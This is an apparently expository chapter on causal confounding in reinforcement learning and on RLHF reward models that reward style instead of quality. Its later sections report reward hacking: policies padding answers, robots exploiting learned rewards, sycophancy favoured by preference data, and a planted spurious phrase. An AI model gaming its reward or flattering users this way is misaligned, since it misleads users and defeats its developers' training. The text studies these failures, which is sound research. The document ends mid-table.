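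In that paper's smallest version of the problem, every quantity is 0 or 1 and the driver always earns the full reward of 1. A program that copies the driver's choices as closely as the footage allows earns 0.5 on average. The right action depends on a coin flip that only the tail light shows, so no policy that ignores the light can average more than 0.5.

A program that learns from recorded outcomes has a further problem, because it may learn to avoid the action that kept the driver safe.

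### When braking looks dangerous

Suppose the tail light is on 20% of the time. The driver brakes 90% of the time when the light is on and 10% of the time when it is off. When the light is on, a near miss follows 20% of the time if the car brakes and 80% of the time if it keeps its speed. When the light is off, there are no near misses.

| | Brake | Keep speed |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses in the recording | 13.8% | 2.2% |
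| Near misses if someone sets the action | 4% | 16% |

Braking makes near misses much rarer, but in the recording they are about six times as common after braking, because the driver mostly braked when there was already danger ahead.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with the same reversal. In an invented clinic, doctors give drug A to the oldest fifth of patients and drug B to the rest, and the records omit age. On an age scale from 0 to 1, patients recover with drug A if they are below 0.4. The limit for drug B is lower, and we can set it at 0.3. In the records, nobody on drug A recovers and 37.5% of patients on drug B do. If the clinic gave everyone the same drug, 40% would recover with A and 30% with B.

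### The confounded Markov decision process

The formal model for such data adds a hidden variable to the Markov decision process. At each step t, nature draws a value u_t that the learner never sees, and then

a_t = f(s_t, u_t)

r_t = r(s_t, a_t, u_t)

s_{t+1} = τ(s_t, a_t, u_t)

The function f is the behaviour policy, here the human driver, and τ determines the next state. The same u_t enters all three equations, which makes it a confounder. The goal is to learn a policy π(a|s) that depends only on the recorded state. When the learner acts, π replaces f, so u_t no longer affects the action.

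The ordinary Bellman update estimates the value of an action from the recording as

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a] + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Both the expected reward and the transition probabilities should be conditional on do(a). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about transitions, and the driving example confirms that they can cause the whole error. Let a near miss have a value of −10 and any other next state a value of 0, let braking cost 0.5 for the delay, and set γ to 1. The recorded cost of braking is correct, but the recorded transitions give braking a value of −1.88 and keeping speed a value of −0.22. The true values are −0.9 and −1.6.

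The update then carries the error back to earlier states. Schulte and Poupart calculate the value V of the state for their hockey player, who is close to the goal and shoots half the time. A player who does not shoot has an even chance of staying close to the goal. With the observed scoring rate of one half, V = 1/4 + V/4, so V = 1/3. With the rate for ordered shots, one quarter, V = 1/8 + V/4, so V = 1/6. Using the observed rate therefore overestimates the value of this position and of every earlier position that leads to it.

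### Adjusting for a cause that someone recorded

If the recording includes the tail light, the learner can compare braking with keeping speed separately for each state of the light, and then average the results using how often the light is on overall:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_z P(z | s) P(s′ | s, a, z)

Here z is the recorded common cause. For braking, the sum is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 4%, which is the correct value. A car that has no sensor for the light can use this result to choose the better fixed action, braking every time, which earns −0.9. A car that can see the light can earn −0.5 by braking only when the light is on.

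The learner needs to observe enough variables to block every non-causal route between action and outcome, but not every cause of the action. The action itself must not change those variables. This requirement is weaker than Schulte and Poupart's condition for online learning. In a driving example from Zhang and colleagues, the light affects the driver but has no other influence on the outcome once the positions and speeds of the cars are given. Observing those positions and speeds is then enough, and even plain imitation works. The data cannot confirm that no other common cause remains, so that judgement has to come from knowledge of how people made the decisions.

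Adjustment also requires both actions to occur in each group that it compares. The invented clinic's records don't meet this condition, even with each patient's age added. The patients who would recover only with drug A are those between 0.3 and 0.4, and the doctors gave all of them drug B. No method of averaging the records can show how these patients would have done on drug A.

### Using imperfect traces of a hidden cause

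Sometimes the records contain only an imperfect indicator of the hidden cause, called a proxy. In three simulated decision problems, Da Costa Cunha and colleagues found that policies using a slightly noisy proxy earned more reward than policies that ignored it. With a noisier proxy, the wrong action can still look better. In the greenhouse log, opening the vent seemed to reduce growth by 2.2 points when it actually added 1. Suppose an old thermometer record distinguishes hot days from cool ones with 90% accuracy. If we adjust for its readings as if they were correct, opening the vent still seems to reduce growth by 0.95 points. Among days recorded as cool, those with the vent open were actually hot much more often than those with it shut.

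If we know the thermometer's accuracy, we can correct for its errors. It recorded 82% of the open-vent days as hot. If a share h of those days were truly hot, the recorded share would be 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h), so h = (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. Applying the same correction to the rewards gives −3 for an open vent on hot days and 1 on cool days, and adjustment then gives the right answer. With an accuracy of 55%, we would have to divide by 0.1 instead of 0.8, which would make any sampling error eight times as large. With an accuracy of 50%, the correction is impossible.

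When the accuracy is unknown, a second proxy can sometimes supply the missing information. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use the previous and current observations as two proxies for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty. Their estimate of the reward under a new policy multiplies the recorded probabilities by a chain of correction matrices. Writing x for the observed state, the matrix for step k is

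W_k = P(x_k | x_{k−1}, a_k)⁻¹ P(x_k, x_{k−1} | x_{k−2}, a_{k−1})

The inverse serves the same purpose as the division by 0.8. It exists only if different earlier observations lead to sufficiently different distributions of later ones. The hidden context must also persist. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos point out that the method fails if the context is redrawn at every step, as in the confounded Markov decision process above, because earlier observations then contain no information about the current context.

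They tested the method on a simulated intensive care unit with four recorded states of health, three intensities of treatment and a horizon of nine hours. Each patient has a hidden high-risk or low-risk profile, which the doctor can see. The learned policy earned about 1.4% more reward over 1,000 simulated episodes than one learned without correcting for the confounding, but they reported no margin of error. The method also predicted patients' health more accurately from the second hour onwards.

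The simulation does not satisfy the paper's conditions. The proof also inverts a matrix that relates the observed state to the full state, which includes the risk profile. With four observed states and eight full ones, this matrix is not square, so it has no inverse. A longer stretch of observations might provide enough distinct values, but the paper does not develop this idea.

The method also corrects only the rewards. For the transitions, it keeps the averages that resulted from the doctor's decisions, in which high-risk patients are over-represented among those who received aggressive treatment. It would therefore not help the driving program, whose error is entirely in the transitions.

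### A range instead of a number

If nobody recorded the hidden cause or a usable trace of it, the log can still rule out some values. The method goes back to the economist Charles Manski. On days when the gardener opened the vent, the log contains the true result of opening it. On the other days we do not know what opening it would have done, but the reward could not have been outside its possible limits:

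P(a) E[R | a] + (1 − P(a)) r_min ≤ E[R | do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[R | a] + (1 − P(a)) r_max

In the greenhouse, R = A − 4U, so rewards lie between −4 and 1. The gardener opened the vent on half of all days, and the average recorded reward was −2.6 with the vent open and −0.4 with it shut.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (A = 1) | 0.5 × (−2.6) + 0.5 × (−4) = −3.3 | 0.5 × (−2.6) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.8 | −1 |
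| Shut (A = 0) | 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.2 | 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 | −2 |

Both true values are inside their ranges, but the ranges overlap, so we cannot tell which action is better. Without further assumptions, bounds from a single log can never prove that one action is better than another. If the gardener took one action with probability p and another with probability q, the lower limit for the first is at most p r_max + (1 − p) r_min, and the upper limit for the second is at least q r_min + (1 − q) r_max. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, the second action's upper limit is never below the first action's lower limit.

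A cautious learner might choose the action with the highest guaranteed value. Here it would keep the vent shut, which guarantees at least −2.2, rather than open it, which guarantees only −3.3. The bounds are correct for both actions, but the learner still makes the wrong choice, because a shut vent earns −2 and an open one would earn −1.

Comparing logs from people with different habits can separate the effect of an action from the effect of the hidden cause. Suppose two other gardeners worked in the same greenhouse in similar weather. One nearly always opened the vent and the other rarely did, but both opened it more often on hot days.

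| | Gardener who usually opens | Gardener who rarely opens |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on hot days | 95% | 15% |
| Opens on cool days | 85% | 5% |
| Recorded mean, open | −1.11 | −2.00 |
| Recorded mean, shut | −1.00 | −1.89 |
| Range for opening | −1.4 to −0.9 | −3.8 to 0.7 |
| Range for shutting | −3.7 to 0.8 | −2.1 to −1.6 |

In each log, days with the vent shut have the better average. But the first gardener's log implies that the value of opening is at least −1.4, and the second's implies that the value of shutting is at most −1.6. If the weather and the plants were the same for both gardeners, these bounds prove that opening is better, even though heat confounded both logs.

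### Learning from the worst case

Over many steps, both the reward and the next state are uncertain. A group around Elias Bareinboim at Columbia University has built both into what it calls the causal Bellman equation. The version for the lower limit is

Q_low(s, a) = P(a|s) { E[r | s, a] + γ E[max Q_low(s′, a′) | s, a] } + (1 − P(a|s)) { r_min + γ min max Q_low(s′, a′) }

The first part is the ordinary update, weighted by how often the recorded person chose a. The second part covers the occasions when the person chose another action. It assumes the lowest possible reward, followed by the worst possible next state, which the minimum selects. These assumptions compound from day to day. If the greenhouse controller always opened the vent and discounted later days by 0.9, the 2.5-point range for a single day would become a 25-point range for the whole run.

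*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 report by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, applies this equation to DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. For each recorded step, the modified DQN updates the value of the demonstrator's action in the usual way and pulls the values of all other actions towards the worst case. It estimates the worst next state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest value.

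They hid part of the screen from the learner in 12 games. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent, but the demonstrator, a strong trained program, could. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so shots to the centre looked better than they were. The table shows average scores over five runs of a million steps each. The last row averages all 12 games on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1.

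| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own trials | DQN, demonstrator's data | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Normalised mean | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The new agent beat the demonstrator in seven games despite seeing less. In Gopher, a farmer has to stop a gopher from stealing carrots. The demonstrator followed the gopher as it moved underground, while the agent, which could not see the tunnel, waited near the centre and moved when the gopher dug its way out. In Pong, the agent learned to aim for the corners. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen, and that hiding them helped the agent.

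These are large differences, but confounding probably doesn't explain all of them. The DQN that learned from its own trials had no confounded data and failed almost as completely, so the hidden screen areas or the limit of a million steps must have been enough to make it fail. The DQN that learned from the demonstrator had a further problem, which would exist even if it saw the whole screen. It can overestimate actions that the demonstrator rarely took, and it can't correct the error by trying them. The causal version gives such actions low values, so it stays close to what the demonstrator usually did. The main comparison includes only versions of DQN. A fairer test would add a plain imitator and an algorithm that is cautious for ordinary statistical reasons, such as conservative Q-learning.

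The guarantee also does not strictly cover these games. It assumes that a new hidden value is drawn at every step, but the opponent's position in Pong barely changes from one frame to the next. A tail light that stays on for several seconds also violates this assumption.

### Starting from the best case

A learner that can also act for itself has a safer way to use a confounded log. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), the log only guides the agent's exploration, and the agent's own trials determine what it finally learns. The agent receives the modified reward

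r′ = r + φ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ, called the potential, is a guess at how promising each state is. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. The best policy is therefore the same for any φ. A misleading potential can slow learning down, but in this role the confounded log costs the agent time instead of giving it a wrong answer.

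The method uses an upper limit on each state's value as φ. The equation for this limit is the one above, with the best possible reward and next state in place of the worst. If there are several logs, the method takes the lowest of their upper limits for each state.

The example is a walking robot whose true value is 5.5 when it is stable and 5.0 when it is unstable. Ordinary estimates from the log of a skilled demonstrator, who could sense the right step size, give 10 for both states. Estimates from the log of an unskilled demonstrator give −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, which would discourage the robot from regaining its balance. The upper limits are 9.5 for stable and 9.0 for unstable, which are much too high but differ by the correct amount. The theory does not guarantee that upper limits preserve such differences.

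They also tested the method in small mazes with lava, where wind pushed the agent off course. One demonstrator took a long, safe route. Another took a short route past the lava but moved only when there was no wind. The logs did not record the wind. Agents guided by ordinary estimates from these logs kept trying the short route and falling into the lava, which slowed their learning. The agent guided by upper limits soon settled on the safe route. In an empty room, it did no better than the others.

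*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended this to simulated robots with missing sensors. The logs came from agents that had all the sensors. The learners used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movements, and one version had a recurrent network that could remember past observations. The table shows the best average scores in four of the 18 settings, then the averages over all 18 relative to plain SAC.

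| Missing readings | SAC | SAC with memory | SAC guided by upper limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, all joint and torso angles | 304 | 460 | 305 |
| Cheetah, front-tip angle | 2,013 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 994 | 3,389 |
| Normalised mean, 18 settings | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Normalised median, 18 settings | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

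Guidance from ordinary estimates made results worse, with a normalised mean of 0.85 for conservative Q-learning. Guidance from the upper limits usually helped, most of all when the missing reading was strongly related to later rewards. It did not help when the robot had lost too much information to move properly. Individual results are uncertain. For example, the five hopper runs without the thigh angle had standard deviations of 836 with guidance and 1,123 without guidance.

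Memory had the highest mean but the lowest median of the three, because it did extremely well in a few settings and badly in others. Where it worked, the robot could presumably infer the missing reading from earlier observations. Proxies rely on the same idea, which suggests trying to recover the hidden variable before resorting to bounds.

The limits in this study are also approximate. In continuous movement, any exact action has probability zero, so Juliani and colleagues replace P(a|s) with a probability density, which can exceed 1. They also average over recorded actions instead of using the best one, and search only nearby states for the best next state. The result may no longer be a true upper limit. This can affect how fast the robot learns, but the potential doesn't change which policy is best.

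### What the agent was about to do

Confounding can affect an agent even when it learns from its own trials, which is supposed to prevent the problem because the agent knows what influenced its actions. In 2015 Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl described such a case in bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few actions. They added a hidden cause that influences both the agent's choice and the payout.

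Suppose a casino has two slot machines and can predict which one will attract a gambler on a given evening, perhaps from the lighting and how much the gambler has drunk. It sets that machine to pay out 20% of the time and the other 60%. The gambler is drawn to each machine equally often and does not know why.

| | Plays left | Plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn to the left machine | 20% | 60% |
| Drawn to the right machine | 60% | 20% |
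| Chooses by coin flip | 40% | 40% |

A gambler who follows the attraction wins 20% of the time on either machine and concludes that both are poor. A randomised trial gives the correct average for each machine, 40%, which is no reason to prefer one. Neither result shows that the best policy is to notice the attraction and play the other machine, which wins 60% of the time.

To find this policy, the gambler can note which machine seems attractive before each game, then flip a coin to decide which one to play, and keep a separate average for each of the four combinations of attractive machine and machine played. Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. It takes more trials than an ordinary experiment because each combination needs its own average. The gambler must also be able to form an intention without acting on it, and the casino must not react to the change of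 plan.

The casino example does not contradict Schulte and Poupart's theorem, because the theorem assumes that an agent observes the causes of its own choice, and the gambler doesn't observe all of them. The theorem applies once the attraction counts as an observation, since the hidden causes influence the choice only through it. The example also shows that valid averages may not be enough, because the coin-flipping gambler has no false beliefs about either machine and still wins less often than possible.

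Software that stores all its inputs gains nothing from noting its own inclination. Inclinations matter more when a person and a program share a decision, because the person's inclination may reveal something the program can't observe. A car that can't sense tail lights could detect the driver's foot moving towards the brake. In the driving example, the car earns −0.9 if it always brakes, which is the best it can do without this information, and −0.65 if it brakes only when the driver was about to.

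In that case the car does best by leaving the decision to the driver, while the gambler in the casino does best by overruling the first impulse. Knowing the inclination is not enough to tell which of these applies. That requires comparing the results of following it with the results of going against it, which on a road means sometimes keeping speed when the driver wanted to brake.

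## Reward models that learn style instead of quality

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question such as how to prepare for a job interview. To train a language model on such questions, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices and use its scores as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

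Preferred answers often share features such as length, headings or a confident tone. The reward model can learn to reward these features whether or not they improve the answer, and the policy then learns to produce them. This can happen even without environmental noise, because the misleading association is in the reward model's training data.

### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

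P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a difference of 1.39 means an 80% chance. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected.

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the raters always choose the correct one without caring about length. The correct answer also happens to be the longer one in 80% of pairs, because careful writers both get things right and explain more. The reward model can't check every fact, so its own impression of which answer is correct is right in only 75% of pairs. If the two clues err independently, the scores that fit best are

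looking correct: ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10

being longer: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

The reward model therefore scores a long answer that looks wrong higher than a short one that looks right. It predicts 80% of the raters' choices, and more comparisons of the same kind would change neither number. The writers' care is a confounder because it affects both an answer's length and the rater's choice.

In RLHF, the policy usually maximises the reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model it started as, π_ref. The best policy is then proportional to

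π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

A bonus of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 4^(1/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 0.1. Once the policy pads all its answers, length no longer indicates whether they are correct, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher. The policy's own trials can't reveal the mistake, because longer answers do get more reward, just as answers with the word "python" did from the faulty grader.

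Agreement with the user is a harder case. According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants all tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and that human preference data tended to favor answers matching the user's views over accurate ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the reward model inherits this association and the policy amplifies it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the direction of the shift depends on the bias in the comparisons, so this result is not inevitable. But where raters do choose flattery, it causes their choice, unlike length in the example above, and a reward model that rewards it has correctly learned what they prefer.

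### Accurate rewards that train bad robots

High accuracy on held-out comparisons does not rule out this kind of error. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, before most of the work on language models. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons, with preferences generated from a known true reward so that human bias could not affect them.

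| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching a target (reacher) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were higher for these failing policies than for the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning algorithm was not at fault. In the reacher's data, fast movement was slightly correlated with a high reward. The trained arm folded up and spun at speeds absent from the comparisons. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward model could use the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and then on behind the head.

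Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reacher a lot. It didn't help with feeding, where the task needs the misleading input, which was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%, although a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same limited view. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the robot for leaving the situations covered by the comparisons, but performance got even worse because the robot exploited the penalty too.

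### Keeping only what holds everywhere

A learner with data from several circumstances can check which relations are stable. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the program learns to recognise landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the shape of a cow does not. Arjovsky and colleagues call each data set an environment, and propose keeping only predictors whose relation to the target is the same in all environments.

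They illustrate this with three equations:

X₁ = noise with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

We can read X₁ as the accuracy of an answer, Y as its rating, and X₂ as how often people share it. A regression that predicts Y from X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ the weight 1/(s + 1) and X₂ the weight s/(s + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with s = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with s = 20. The regression relies almost entirely on sharing, so it fails when someone pays for fake shares. A regression on accuracy alone gives accuracy a weight of 1 in both environments.

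Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns the rule into an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w is the best choice for Φ in every environment e

Φ turns the input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and R^e is the average error in environment e. Since this is hard to solve, Arjovsky and colleagues let Φ make the whole prediction and minimise

Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

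Here w is a single number that multiplies every prediction. If scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in one environment, the gradient for that environment is not zero and the penalty grows. In the example, two environments are enough to single out X₁. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ with squared error, both gradients are zero only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1, and the error term rules out a = 0.

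Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) brought invariance to reinforcement learning in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. They consider families of environments that share their hidden states, dynamics and rewards but look different, such as a robot filmed against different backgrounds. An agent can ignore the background if it keeps every variable that affects the reward, directly or through later states. When balancing a pole on a cart, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward, but the agent also needs their velocities to predict the return. This rule would also keep a traffic light, which the controllability filters would discard because the agent can't control it.

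When the variables are given and the relations are linear, Zhang and colleagues use statistical tests to find the right variables, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, they train an encoder whose output should predict rewards and next states without revealing which environment an image came from. When trained with two background colours, the method's predictions for a simulated cheetah generalised to new colours better than those of a model trained on the pooled data. With only one background, the method could not distinguish the cheetah's movement from its surroundings. They also tried IRM, which improved very slowly and was "very brittle to tune in practice".

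### Too few environments, or too similar

The constraint can remove a correlation only if it varies between environments. Two random halves of one data set are useless as environments, because every correlation is the same in both. If s were 10 in both environments above, the ordinary regression would satisfy the constraint while putting nine tenths of its weight on sharing.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how many environments IRM needs for classification. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of misleading features. Otherwise it relies on misleading features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the right one. By this count, ten independent aspects of style would require eleven sufficiently different sets of comparisons.

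For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some predictors nearly minimise the penalised objective and look invariant on the training data, but behave like ordinary predictors on data that differ enough. Their accuracy is close to zero where the misleading correlation reverses. The proof does not establish how often training finds such predictors. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) also points out that, with enough background features, a model can reach zero training error from the background alone, and a penalty computed from training error then cannot detect this reliance. Large reward models may well have enough capacity to do this.

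Preference data are also rarely sorted into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one way to infer the split, using auxiliary information about each example. Two recent methods for reward models are meant to work without predefined environments.

### Crome: changing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create the missing variation by rewriting answers. In their method, called Crome, a language model lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then makes a good answer worse in one attribute, or a weaker answer better in one, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version of each pair.

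Crome also takes pairs of answers and attaches an unrelated question to them. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the answers differ in length or format. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, a tied pair adds

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

to the loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes, which is the method's main attraction.

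Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and RRM, an earlier method that also mixes answers with other questions. The pairwise versions below judge two answers together instead of scoring each separately.

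| Base model and type | Ordinary, average | RRM, average | Crome, average | RRM, hard chat | Crome, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
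| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | 49.3 | 53.6 |

Crome has the best average in every row, mostly because of its scores on safety and reasoning questions. It scores lower than RRM in three of six cases on hard chat questions and in five of six on ordinary chat.

reWordBench tests robustness more directly, by paraphrasing the inputs or adding irrelevant text and punctuation. With the largest base model, the pairwise version of Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its lead on the altered inputs therefore seems to come from being more accurate to begin with.

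A reward model could satisfy the tied pairs by giving all answers to the wrong question the same low score, and still favor long answers to the right one. One of the paper's comparisons fits this possibility. Srivastava and colleagues tried another kind of tie, in which the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its style. The question stays relevant, so the reward model can't satisfy these ties in the same way. They gave the best results on reWordBench, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench.

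### CausalRM: splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the reward model instead of the data. Their CausalRM splits the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into 128 "causal" numbers and 512 "non-causal" ones. Only the causal numbers affect the reward. A second predictor learns to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal numbers, while training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. Other loss terms limit how much information each part carries and require the two parts together to reproduce the original representation.

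CausalRM predicted preferences slightly better than the alternatives in three runs per method. The table shows average accuracy. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the representation.

| Comparisons | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, same sources as training | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Maths, other sources | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
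| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |

Yang and colleagues also planted a spurious cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. They then tested on data where the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7.

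This is a good result, but the method's stated principle doesn't explain it. The planted phrase appears only in the preferred answer in 64% of training pairs and only in the rejected answer in 4%, so it strongly predicts the rater's choice. The training objective moves such predictors out of the non-causal part and doesn't distinguish the phrase from real quality. Without data from different environments or altered answers, the objective can't ensure that the part the method calls "causal" is causal.

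The limits on information probably account for much of the method's accuracy gain. When Yang and colleagues removed them from both parts, accuracy on this test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, well below the standard reward model's 59.2%. Such limits may favor broad features over a single phrase, but they don't guarantee that the model won't rely on a cue that is both simple and strongly predictive.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

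Ignoring style is easy once someone has listed what counts as style, but making that list is the hard part. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built a version of PPO that ignores spurious inputs "by construction", and it closed 99.8% to 100% of the performance gap those inputs caused.

Some answers need to be long. A proof needs its steps, and a short answer about a medicine may leave out a warning. Even in the example with the careful writers, where raters didn't care about length, it helped predict their choices. A reward model that ignored length would predict 75% of those choices instead of 80%, so an ordinary benchmark would score the corrected model lower. The bias can also favor short answers, as it did on maths problems in the rival reward models that Yang and colleagues tested. A penalty on length would have made that bias worse.

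Stylistic features are also correlated with one another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A reward that penalises length could therefore favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues add that no amount of preference data alone can fully determine which features are spurious.

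Crome leaves the decision to a language model, which may have the same biases as the reward model it is meant to correct. If the language model lengthens answers whenever it makes them clearer, every improved answer trains the reward model to score longer answers higher. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing a real quality can also change the style, but their theoretical guarantee assumes that it can't. Under that and other idealised assumptions, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes.

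The choice of language model matters. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the writer, the pairwise version of Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B, it led by 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the second result as a sign that Crome's strength lies in its causal method, but changing the writer roughly halved the lead.

Using a language model's standards can help when raters reward flattery. A method that correctly recovers the causes of the raters' choices would keep flattery, while Crome can leave it out if its language model doesn't list agreement as a quality. The reward then partly reflects the language model's criteria for a good answer instead of the raters'.

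### When a policy optimises against the repaired reward

Benchmarks test a reward model on answers that did not come from the policy being trained. Training pushes the policy toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, including kinds of answers that no comparison covered.

Srivastava and colleagues tested this in a mild form, by generating N answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. At N = 32, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. The ratio was about the same at N = 4, so Crome's advantage did not shrink as N grew. But choosing the best of 32 can make an answer at most 32 times as likely, whereas in the earlier example RLHF could change the odds a million-fold.

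Yang and colleagues went further and trained policies with PPO. On maths problems they could check the final answers without relying on any reward model:

| Reward model used in training | GSM8K and MATH | Five other maths sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

During training with CausalRM, true accuracy and predicted reward moved together, whereas with the other reward models accuracy declined to varying degrees while predicted reward stayed high. The policy trained with InfoRM collapsed because it increasingly cut its solutions short and left out the required box around the final answer, which makes InfoRM a poor baseline. CausalRM's lead over GoalRM is only 1.5 and 1.1 points. Training also started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21 points from random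 rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so some of the improvement may not come from the reward models.

These measurements would also miss a policy that replaces one bad behavior with another. Lamparth and colleagues produced such a case when they used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B on a leading reward model's score minus a length penalty. They did four runs at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
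|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
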